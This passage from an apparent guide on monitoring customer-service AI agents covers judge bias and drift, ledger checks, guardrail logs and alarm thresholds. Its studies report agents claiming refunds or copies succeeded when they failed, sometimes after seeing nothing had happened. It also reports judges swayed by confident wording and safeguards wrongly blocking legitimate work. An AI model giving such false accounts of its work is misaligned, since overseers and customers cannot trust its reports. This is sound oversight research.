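Norman and colleagues found that this bias varies widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none, GPT-5.4 favored one position about 58% of the time, and Qwen 3 8B did so about 69% of the time. Repeating the question doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs again, because it kept making the same mistake. The retailer can instead ask about each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. The study found almost no preference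 for longer answers, a bias that was a serious problem in 2023. However, it used only one set of instructions and switched off the models' reasoning.

Judges may also favor models related to them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers, 9,312 times in all. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, to separate favoritism from differences in answer quality. Each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge. Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable to it, which may explain part of the preference. Answer order was a bigger problem, since 55% of verdicts reversed when the two answers were swapped. The models, which included Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were old by current standards.

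More recent evidence is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures in answers from their own model family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. The results may differ because checking for a specific fault depends less on taste than ranking does. Specific questions may not fully prevent the bias, though, since Awuni and colleagues cite *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as finding it in scoring against written criteria too.

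The danger for the retailer is greatest when it compares model suppliers. If it is choosing between Claude and GPT for the assistant and its judge is a Claude model, a preference of a few points for Claude could decide the result. The retailer should use a judge from a third model family, or measure the judge's recall and false-positive rate separately on each candidate's conversations.

### When the judge itself changes

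Providers update and retire models, so most deployers eventually have to replace their judge. Suppose the new version has the same recall but a false-positive rate of 2% instead of 1%. The failure rate on the dashboard would rise from 2% to about 3% even if the assistant had not changed. With the old judge, the true failure rate would have had to rise by about 4.5 points to produce the same increase.

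*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of the same models score a fixed set of research proposals.

| Change of judge | Effect on the scores |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Possibly stricter, and in a different order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score |
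| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Stricter, by 0.45 to 0.73 standard deviations |

The Mistral result is the most worrying because the new version still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so anyone who read a few would have thought it was working. The same version did not collapse in this way when it scored code, so the retailer can't rely on a test from another field. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested several releases of the MiniMax model, and Zhang and Yang report that it found no reliable gain in accuracy from one release to the next.

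Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before switching judges, on examples of known quality. If the new judge gives most examples the same score, the deployer should not use it. If it ranks the examples in a different order, the deployer should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the deployer can adjust for the difference. The retailer's yes-or-no questions make this simpler, because it can run the new judge on the conversations from its last audit and recalculate recall and the false-positive rate.

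Providers sometimes change a model without notice, and a colleague may edit the judge's instructions without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled examples and regularly mixing them in with the live conversations for the judge to score. The examples never change, so a shift in their scores beyond normal noise can only come from the judge. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. Li also tried the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, which raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

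### When to repeat the audit

A judge can also become less accurate even when nobody has changed it. *PromptOps* (2026) attributes this to changes in users' behavior, the application's policies or the mix of cases. Li's fixed examples can't reveal the problem because they contain none of the new conversations. Luo and Gao advise remeasuring the net detection rate after any change to the product, traffic, guidelines, reference labels, judge instructions or underlying model.

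| What changed | What the retailer has to do |
| --- | --- |
| The judge's model or instructions | Run the new judge on conversations that people have already labeled |
| The assistant's model, instructions or tools | Label new conversations |
| What customers ask about, such as a product recall | Label new conversations, with extra ones on the new subject |
| The returns policy or the definition of a failure | Relabel the old conversations that the change affects, and label some new ones |

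The retailer won't notice every change, so it should also audit 100 random conversations every week. Labeling them takes a little over three hours, and people may already be reading about that many to look for new kinds of failure. At the failure rate in this example, each week's batch would contain about five failures, far too few to measure recall. After 21 weeks, the batches would add up to an audit of 2,100 conversations, but an average over five months could hide the fact that the judge had recently become worse.

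## Checking whether an agent did what it reported

An audit can't correct a mistake that the judge and the reviewers both make. For example, they may both believe a false refund message when the trace lacks the refund call's result. The retailer can check the assistant's claim against the payment system's own ledger of refunds.

### How often agents falsely report success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a phone company to the simulated airline and shop. The agents used models from eight families. After each run, the benchmark compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left, and in 1,730 runs the two didn't match. Advani used phrases in the agent's closing message to sort these failures into claims of success (such as "has been processed") and honest failures (such as "I'm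 unable to").

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failures. For airline and retail, the paper's introduction gives a range of 44–52% and its abstract gives 45–48%. With either range, about one retail run in ten ended in a false success.

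Telecom differs because the customer can check the result. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the simulated customer has to rely on what the agent says. The telecom tasks involve fixing a device, and a customer whose phone still has no signal can say so before the conversation ends. This probably explains some of the gap, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain, it had only 15 false successes, and its tasks also differed in other ways. The retailer could cheaply give its customers a similar way to check by showing the refund's status from the payment system next to the chat.

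The share of failures that agents reported as successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its reasoning text, Qwen tended to infer that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. *RUIBench* (2026) found the same problem outside customer service, when the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again.

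Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them. But the labels depend only on the closing message and the final database, so they don't show which claim was false. An agent that exchanged the wrong item and truthfully said it had made an exchange would count as a false success. Some of the 616 cases are therefore probably wrong actions that the agent reported truthfully, which the retailer would also want to find.

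### Why a transcript can mislead a judge

Advani gave five LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mixture of false and true successes. AUROC measures the chance that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64.

One reason is that confident language persuades judges. In a small experiment, Advani took failed runs in which the agent had reported its failure and had GPT-4o rewrite only the last message as a confident report of success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 runs, although the tool calls and the outcome had not changed.

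Persuasion is only part of the problem, because removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.640. Often the transcript doesn't show whether the action succeeded. If the refund tool returns "success" when it has only accepted a request, the transcript looks the same whether or not the refund went through.

A judge in this position can also fail to accept work that succeeded. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, had agents copy files to another storage site or delete them everywhere, with a 30-second deadline. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted none of the 23 failed copies, but it also didn't accept 20 of the 33 successful ones. It accepted none of the 40 successful deletions, in most cases giving no definite verdict. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and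 Attribution*, report that a Mistral judge called 99% of runs failures when about 10% had succeeded.

Judges do better with direct evidence. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final camera images recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that a judge could generally identify unsupported claims of success from the agent's tool calls. Asking a judge whether the tool results support the refund message is therefore still worthwhile, but the judge can't find a failure that those results don't show.

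### A check against the refund ledger

For refunds, the retailer can replace most of the judge's work with a lookup:

1. Extract the claim from the assistant's message. A small model can turn "the $40 is on its way back to your card" into three fields: refund, complete, $40.
2. Write down what the ledger should show, and by when. Take the order from the customer's account and request, not from the assistant's tool call. If the assistant refunded the wrong order, a check that reused its order number would find a refund and pass it.
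3. Look up the order in the ledger through a read-only connection that the assistant doesn't control. Ignore refunds from before the conversation, because an old refund could match by accident.
4. Compare the recipient, the amount, the status and the number of refunds.
5. If the entry is missing or pending, look again at regular intervals until the deadline.
6. Record the claim as confirmed, contradicted or undecided. If the ledger is unavailable, the claim is undecided.
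7. Run the comparison in the other direction too. For every refund that the assistant started, check that it told the customer.

For a message that says "Your $40 refund has been issued", the results could be:

| The ledger shows | Result | What the retailer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One $40 refund, sent | Confirmed | Nothing |
| One $40 refund, awaiting approval | Contradicted | Tell the customer that a manager has to approve it |
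| One $25 refund, sent | Contradicted | Pay the other $15 or correct the message |
| Two $40 refunds, sent | Contradicted | Pass the case to staff |
| No refund, before the deadline | Undecided | Look again |
| No refund, after the deadline | Contradicted | Find out whether the request is still in progress before sending another |

If 10,000 conversations a week concern refunds, extracting the claims with the cheapest judge model would cost about $6.50 a week, and the lookups would cost almost nothing.

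This gives the ledger priority over the conversation, and recent research systems do the same. *Veritas* (2026), which generates checks for agent tasks, includes a rule that the database overrides the dialogue on any question the database can answer. In one of its examples, a banking customer gives a date of birth but the agent never records an identity check. Searching the dialogue for "date of birth" could pass this conversation, but checking the database would fail it. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) rebuilds the shopping cart from the successful tool results and uses a judge only for questions the record can't answer, such as the quality of an explanation.

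#### Delayed updates

If new refunds take up to ten minutes to appear in the ledger, a single lookup at the end of the conversation will flag many true messages as false. A single lookup can also miss failures. In the storage study, a check that read the system's state once, when the agent reported success, accepted 9 of 16 failed deletions as successful.

The retailer should record the result at the time of the message separately from the final result. If a manager approves the kettle refund two hours later, the customer gets the money, but "has been issued" was false when the assistant wrote it. If the retailer kept only the final result, its statistics could omit false messages like this one. Orzechowski and colleagues likewise leave a missed deadline on the record even if the task later succeeds.

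A missing entry also doesn't prove that it is safe to retry the refund. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that after a timeout, the original request may have failed, succeeded or still be in progress. A second request could pay the customer twice. Many payment systems accept an idempotency key, a label that the application reuses when it repeats a request, so that the system can recognize and ignore the duplicate. This works only while the key is valid. If the payment system guarantees that every request finishes within 15 minutes, the retailer can wait that long, allow for the ledger's delay, and then treat a missing entry as evidence that no refund took place. Without a valid key or such a guarantee, a person should handle the case.

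#### Partial updates

Suppose the customer also returned a $20 mug, and the assistant says it has refunded both items. If the ledger shows only $40, a check that looks for any refund on the order would still pass the message. The retailer should check each item against the ledger and retry only the missing refund, since repeating the whole request could refund the kettle twice. Similarly, a tool that updates several records can return an error after changing some of them.

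#### Holding the message until the ledger agrees

The retailer can run this check after the conversation, or use it as a guardrail and hold the refund message until the ledger shows the refund. Orzechowski and colleagues tested the second approach with seven models on 112 file-copying tasks, adding a delay to half of them. A separate program checked the storage system every three seconds and released the agent's report only when the file had arrived. If the file hadn't arrived in time, the program waited longer or sent the agent back to try again. The program released reports for 109 tasks, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three tasks ended with an explicit statement that success was unverified. The extra work increased charges by 5% to 17% for the two models whose charges the study measured.

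Telling the assistant to check its own work would help less than the separate program. Without that program, agents falsely reported 21 of the 23 failed copies as complete, and in 20 of those cases they had looked at the system first. In six cases, the agent saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway. In five, it treated the system's acceptance of a transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, much like mistaking "success; awaiting manager's approval" for a refund. In a follow-up test, giving agents the exact target and deadline cut failures from 23 of 56 to 8 of 56, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

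The retailer can hold a message for a few seconds, but not for the hours a manager might take to approve a refund. While approval is pending, the application should tell the customer that it has requested the refund. The check covers only what the ledger records, so it can't show whether the customer was entitled to the money. The retailer would need to check a promise that a colleague will call tomorrow against the callback queue instead.

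### Classifiers trained on past runs

Some claims have no convenient record to check against, and the monitoring team may not have access to every system. Advani therefore trained simple classifiers to tell false successes from true ones by the words and word pairs in a run. They take about a millisecond per run and find many more false successes than the best judge when each flags the same share of runs for human review.

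| Share of runs flagged | False successes the classifier caught | False successes the best judge caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

Advani concludes from this that the classifier recovers four to eight times as many cases for the same review effort. The comparison somewhat overstates the classifier's advantage. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch only about 22% of the false successes. Adjusting the judge's 13% catch rate to the classifier's share of false successes raises it to about 16%, so the classifier still has a large lead.

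The classifier's figure may also be too high for new kinds of task. Its AUROC was 0.94 when the training and test runs came from the same pool of tasks, and 0.83 when the test tasks were new. The 72% catch rate is consistent with an AUROC of 0.94. A rough calculation suggests that at 0.83 the classifier would catch about 45%, or about three times the judge's share. Moving the classifier from airline to retail conversations, or the reverse, reduced its AUROC to about 0.69, although 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind brought a simpler version back to between 0.79 and 0.83. The ledger check could supply such labels for refunds without anyone reading the conversations.

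A classifier may also be learning something trivial. Naagarajan and Streif ran a small Llama model on airline and retail tasks and compared ways of ranking its 660 runs.

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Similarity of the text to that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| The model's internal activations | 0.79 |

Counting steps beat comparing texts, even though it requires no understanding of the conversation. Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, did best, but the retailer can't get them from a provider that sells access only through an API. Run length isn't a dependable signal, because failed runs were usually longer than successful ones in the airline tasks but slightly shorter in the retail tasks. The text comparison also did much worse when a different model wrote the customer's messages,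 with its AUROC falling from 0.81 to 0.55.

Before buying a detector, the retailer should compare it with a rule that flags the longest conversations, because flagging by length also caught more failed tasks than the other signals in DigitalOcean's study.

Even a detector that clearly beats this rule will produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif set a combined detector to flag 10% of successful runs, and it caught 63% of failed ones. At that setting, 25% of its flags are correct if 5% of runs fail, and 6% are correct if 1% fail. At the retailer's rate of one false refund message in 500 conversations, the detector would catch about 126 of the 200 cases a week and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so people would have to read about 80 conversations for each real case it caught. The ledger check is much better for refunds. A classifier is more useful for choosing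 which of the other conversations people should read first.

### Checks while the agent is still working

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests checks that can find a failure before the agent finishes. The results support treating omitted steps, invented results and corrupted values separately.

| Failure | Example in the kettle conversation | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
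| Omitted step | The assistant never calls the refund tool | Compare the tool calls with a list of those the task requires |
| Invented result | The assistant announces a $45 refund, but no tool returned that figure | Trace every amount to a tool result or a calculation from tool results |
| Plausible corrupted value | The order database wrongly gives the price as $14, and the assistant refunds $14 | Compare the price with a separate record, such as the original card payment |

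Omissions are the easiest to catch. A few lines of code found all seven runs that had stopped silently, by checking whether each run ended with an empty message or an unfinished tool call. Invented results are harder to catch with a monitor that looks for unusual behavior, because an agent can make up a number while otherwise behaving normally. Dubey's monitor of this type caught only one of three invented results. In a later test, rules that recalculated totals from the tool results caught all 26, although Dubey had deliberately provoked those.

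Neither method catches a corrupted value that looks plausible. The $14 came from a tool, the assistant repeated it accurately, and every required call took place. Rules can detect a badly formatted result, but not an incorrect number in the expected format.

On one set of runs, Dubey's rules caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 successful runs, while the behavior monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of successful runs. On new tasks, the same rules caught 93% of failures with no false alarms in 64 successful runs. This is strong evidence for using rules when the right answer can be calculated, but by the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.7% even with no false alarms in 64 runs. The tasks also used simulated tools and had totals that a program could recompute. In the version of the kettle case where the assistant left out the manager's approval, it had called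 the refund tool and stated the right amount, so it would pass rules that check only calls and amounts, and the retailer would need another rule for the refund's status.

An early warning can also help repair the run. When Dubey returned failed runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed, 45% recovered, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again. Giving the agent the correct figure worked no better. The retailer could do this only before a refund, because returning the conversation to an earlier step doesn't reverse the payment.

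#### Signs of a stalled run

Cheaper checks can show that an agent is making no progress. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated actions, searches that produced no new information, and several tool errors in a row. They ran a team of three agents on 165 research questions, and 67 runs ended without a usable answer. These signs had triggered a warning in 56 of the 67. On average, 58.1% of the tokens in those 56 runs came after the first warning, so stopping or redirecting the runs at that point could have saved more than half of their tokens.

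However, 27 of the 98 runs that produced a usable answer also triggered a warning, so stopping every run at the first warning would be a mistake. The retailer could instead have the assistant try another approach or offer to transfer the customer to a person after, say, the third identical order lookup. These warnings do little to detect false success. "Usable" meant only that the system had produced an answer it rated as good enough. Li and colleagues had a model grade 30 of those answers, and it marked 12 as correct.

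### Finding the step that went wrong

An engineer who knows that a run failed still has to find out what to fix. Researchers treat this as a separate task, called failure attribution, which usually starts from a run already known to have failed.

Three projects from 2025 shaped the field. MAST lists 14 types of failure in systems with several agents, based on more than 1,600 traces. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes from MAST that poor coordination and design do as much harm as individual model errors. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a method can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Dubey reports that the original methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues had people mark the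 errors in 148 long traces. The best model scored 11% when it had to give both the location and the type of each error.

Giving a newer model the whole trace and asking for the answer has barely improved these results. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from larger models on Who&When. Breaking the task into parts works much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which earlier results each step used, then traces the error through that map. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, overlooked a film at step 16, and gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA traced the wrong count to step 16. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5.4 judge each span separately and then combine the results.

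| Benchmark | Benchmark's original paper, 2025 | Whole trace at once, 2026 | Task in parts, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, exact step | 14.2% | 14.7–17.9% | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| Who&When Pro, text traces, exact step | n/a | 68.3–71.7% | 80.3% (Deng and colleagues) |
| TRAIL, research tasks, location and type | 18.3% | 14.6% | 61.6% (Madvil and colleagues) |
| TRAIL, coding tasks, location and type | 5.0% | 1.4% | 63.8% (Madvil and colleagues) |

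The higher scores on Who&When Pro partly reflect how its creators made it. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. Planted errors seem easier to locate, just as they are easier for grounding detectors to catch. The TRAIL scores measure how often a method's error reports were correct, so they don't show how many errors it missed. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a tooling vendor whose method they were testing.

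The position of the faulty step can also explain some of the scores. In three of the sets of failures that Naagarajan and Streif built from airline and retail tasks, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of those agents had given up and the labels placed the fault at the step where they did. On the two halves of Who&When, the best fixed-position rule scores 12% and 16%. Models given the whole trace at once do hardly better than this rule, which ignores what the trace contains, though the 52.7% is well above it.

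Some failures have no single faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found that only 66 contained an action that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent could still have finished the task when it stopped. The version of the kettle case with no refund call is similar, because nothing the assistant did before its final message prevented the refund.

The retailer probably doesn't need automatic attribution for conversations this short. An engineer can read the six-step kettle trace in a minute or two, and the ledger shows which claim to start from. On Who&When, Deng and colleagues' method comes within three steps of the error 72% of the time. That would help with a trace of several hundred steps but hardly at all with a trace of six.

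## Reading guardrail triggers, dashboards and alerts

An engineer usually opens a trace because of a complaint, a guardrail trigger or a dashboard alert. Triggers and alerts are easy to misread, because the number of triggers depends on the guardrail as well as on the conversations.

### What a trigger contains

Suppose the retailer's guardrail stops a reply that seems to contain a card number. The log entry might look like this.

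| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Rule | Card numbers in replies, version 14 |
| Text checked | Assistant's reply |
| Score | 0.91 |
| Threshold | 0.80 |
| Action | Blocked |

Commercial products store similar fields. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires a risk category and a severity, and has optional fields for the rule's name and version, the decision and a score from 0 to 1. It has no field for the threshold, so an investigator would have to look that up in the version of the rule that was in force. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* has a confidence level (none, low, medium or high) instead of a numerical score. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guardrail can block the text, mask the sensitive part, or let everything through and only record what it detected. The retailer should count these actions separately, since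 only blocking and masking change what the customer sees.

The entry often leaves out the text that triggered the rule. Microsoft bans personal data from the finding's metadata, so the metadata could contain "pattern:ssn" but not the number itself. Storing the checked text is opt-in. This protects customers, but without the text a reviewer can't tell whether the guardrail blocked a card number or a 16-digit parcel number. The retailer could keep blocked text in the same restricted storage as customers' messages.

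A wrongful block can be a silent failure. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* (2026), a vendor's product guide, explains that when its guardrail blocks a person's message, the person receives a standard notice as an ordinary model reply, while an agent making the same call usually gets an error. The retailer's error rate would therefore not rise even if the guardrail blocked ordinary questions from hundreds of customers.

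The trigger log also omits violations that the guardrail missed. Suppose 100 replies a week would reveal another customer's details and the guardrail stops 90 of them. If an update weakens the guardrail so that it stops only 45, the trigger count falls by half, which looks like an improvement. A count of zero may mean that someone switched the guardrail off or that traffic no longer passes through it. The retailer can test for this by sending a known violation through the system every week.

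*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at Uber that checks messages to and from customer-facing agents. It logs the decision, the rule's version and the outcome for every interaction, including those it allows. Uber measures the guardrail's errors separately from its block rate. A stronger model judges unlabeled examples without seeing the guardrail's decision, and people then review the cases where the two disagree, along with a sample where they agree.

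### Why the count rises

The retailer should first divide the number of triggers by the number of messages checked, because a busy week produces more triggers even if nothing else has changed. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists both numbers, and CloudWatch can split the triggers by type of rule, by guardrail version, and by whether the guardrail checked an input or an output. If the rate has also risen, there are five common causes.

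| Cause | Example | Does today's guardrail flag more of last month's messages? | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited rule | An engineer lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 | Yes | The rule's version history |
| Updated classifier | The vendor retrains the model behind the rule | Yes | The vendor's release dates |
| Changed model | The assistant's new model repeats more order details | No | Replies from the old and new models to the same customer messages |
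| Different users | A product recall brings angry messages | No | Whether triggers come from many accounts and concern one subject |
| Attack | Someone keeps trying to obtain other customers' data | No | Whether triggers come from a few accounts or nearly identical messages |

The comparison in the third column shows whether the guardrail or the conversations changed. If the trigger rate has risen from 1.1% to 2.2%, the retailer can run last month's messages through today's guardrail and compare the results with the decisions in its log. If today's guardrail flags 2.2% of them, a change in the guardrail explains the rise. If it still flags 1.1%, the messages have changed. A result in between suggests both. The comparison requires the text of last month's messages, including those that passed, so a deployer that stores no text can't make it.

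An edit to a guardrail's rules can greatly change how often it blocks messages, which on a dashboard could look like the start of an attack. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their list of permitted ones, the share of legitimate test messages that the guardrail blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%, while the share of violations it missed fell from 4.7% to 2.0%.

### How many triggers are real

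Suppose 0.1% of the retailer's 100,000 weekly conversations contain a violation, and the guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Triggered | Did not trigger | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 triggers, or about 8%, are real. In general, with prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

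share of triggers that are real = *rp* ÷ [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

False alarms dominate because there are 999 sound conversations for every violation. Even catching all 100 violations would barely help, since only 9% of triggers would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with recall unchanged, would raise that share to 47%.

The share of alerts that are real also depends heavily on how common violations are. *StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors for agents that overstep their instructions, calculates that 60% of an LLM judge's alerts would be real. The judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, and 8.1% of the test runs contained a violation. With the same error rates and the retailer's prevalence of 0.1%, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real. A deployer should therefore ask a vendor for the detector's recall and false-positive rate, then calculate the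 share using its own estimate of prevalence.

### Measured error rates

Several recent studies tested guardrails on legitimate messages or actions as well as harmful ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on the actions of the company's coding agent. *PGuard* (2026) reports how often versions of a new guardrail blocked harmless messages in real traffic. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares four existing products on medical questions.

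| Guardrail | Tested on | Legitimate items blocked | Violations missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber's guardrail | Live use | Under 1% | Under 2% |
| Uber's guardrail | Written test messages | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 10,000 real actions by staff's agents; 52 real harmful actions | 0.4% | 17% |
| *PGuard*, several versions | Harmless real text traffic | 3.7–5.1% of users' messages; 2.3–2.8% of replies | n/a |
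| Three open guardrail models | 1,000 harmless and 1,100 high-risk medical questions | 3.8–7.4% | 1–5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | The same medical questions | 0.2% | 54% |

Guardrails with the lowest false-positive rates can still miss many risky requests. OpenAI's service rarely blocked a harmless medical question, but it let through more than half of the high-risk ones. The Uber and Claude Code figures come from companies testing their own systems, which they had tuned for a particular use. The 17% figure is based on only 52 harmful actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

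Using a smaller guardrail model to save money or time can block many customers' legitimate requests. Pal and colleagues tried a 3-billion-parameter model, which blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests. The 30-billion-parameter model they chose blocked at most 1% of the same requests and was only slightly slower.

#### Errors per message and per conversation

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without its unit, such as per message or per conversation. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of industrial plants, gives the example of a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would raise about 29 false alarms a day. If the retailer's guardrail checks five customer messages and five replies in each conversation, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 9.6%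 of conversations with no real problem will contain a false trigger, affecting roughly 9,600 customers a week.

This also makes a figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) harder to interpret. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of coding sessions included at least one blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check was useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of a wrongful block. The 10% figure is therefore not enough to establish that Gusto's blocks were justified, though they may well have been.

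#### What a wrongful block costs

Rules sometimes block legitimate actions because they check only part of the evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 16 runs on one benchmark in which this kind of wrongful block had occurred. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary prose, but the rule checked only a structured list of approved recipients. The retailer would make the same mistake if it blocked every delivery to an unsaved address, even when the customer had just written "please send it to my sister's house".

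The harm from a wrongful block depends on what the blocked person or agent can do next. In Claude Code, a wrongful block usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason and tries something else. People may not have that option. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in their own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant submitting an identity document and waiting several business days. One angry account can't establish how often this happens, but it shows a harm that a false-positive rate doesn't measure.

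The retailer should give blocked customers a quick way to reach a person. Reports from these customers would also help it find rules that trigger wrongly, which is one of the methods listed in Tetrate's *Handling False Positives*, another vendor's guide. The retailer can first run a new rule in detect-only mode, so reviewers can read what it would have blocked before it affects anyone.

### Setting an alarm threshold

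The retailer also has to decide how far a number on its dashboard should move before the software alerts someone. Factories commonly raise an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard errors from its usual value. A standard error is the typical amount a measurement varies by chance from one sample to the next.

Suppose an LLM judge scores a random sample of 2,000 conversations each week and normally flags 2% of them. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 2,000), or 0.31 percentage points. An alarm set three standard errors (about 0.94 points) above the normal rate sounds when the judge flags at least 59 conversations instead of the usual 40.

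With a net detection rate of 0.21, as in the retailer's audit, the true failure rate has to rise by 0.94 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.5 points, to cause this. That is about 4,500 more failed conversations a week. Even then, the alarm goes off in only about half of weeks, because random variation leaves the sample below the threshold in the others.

The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes and for a judge with a net detection rate of 0.55, the last figure Meta reported for model failures. It assumes both judges normally flag 2%.

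| Conversations scored | Three standard errors | Rise in the true rate, judge at 0.21 | Rise in the true rate, judge at 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.2 points | 20 points | 7.6 points |
| 2,000 | 0.94 points | 4.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 100,000 | 0.13 points | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

The first row matters because many problems affect only one group of customers. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 sampled conversations are in Spanish, representing 5,000 a week. The judge normally flags two of the 100, and the alarm goes off at seven. The true failure rate among Spanish speakers would have to rise by 20 points, or 1,000 more failures a week, before an alarm became likely. In the full sample, those 1,000 failures would raise the flag rate by only about 0.2 points, too little to notice.

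#### False alarms and delay

The retailer could make the alarm more sensitive by setting the threshold at two standard errors, so that five flags in 100 would trigger it. But an unchanged group would then trigger it by chance in about 5% of weeks, compared with 0.4% for a threshold of seven flags. If the retailer tracked 50 such groups, it would get two or three false alarms a week instead of one every five weeks.

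*Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) explains that the choice of threshold sets both the false-alarm rate and the average run length, which is the average number of samples before an alarm. According to *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025), a three-standard-error rule on a stable factory process gives one false alarm in about 370 samples. For one metric checked weekly, that is about one false alarm every seven years. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts the rate to one in about 137,000 samples.

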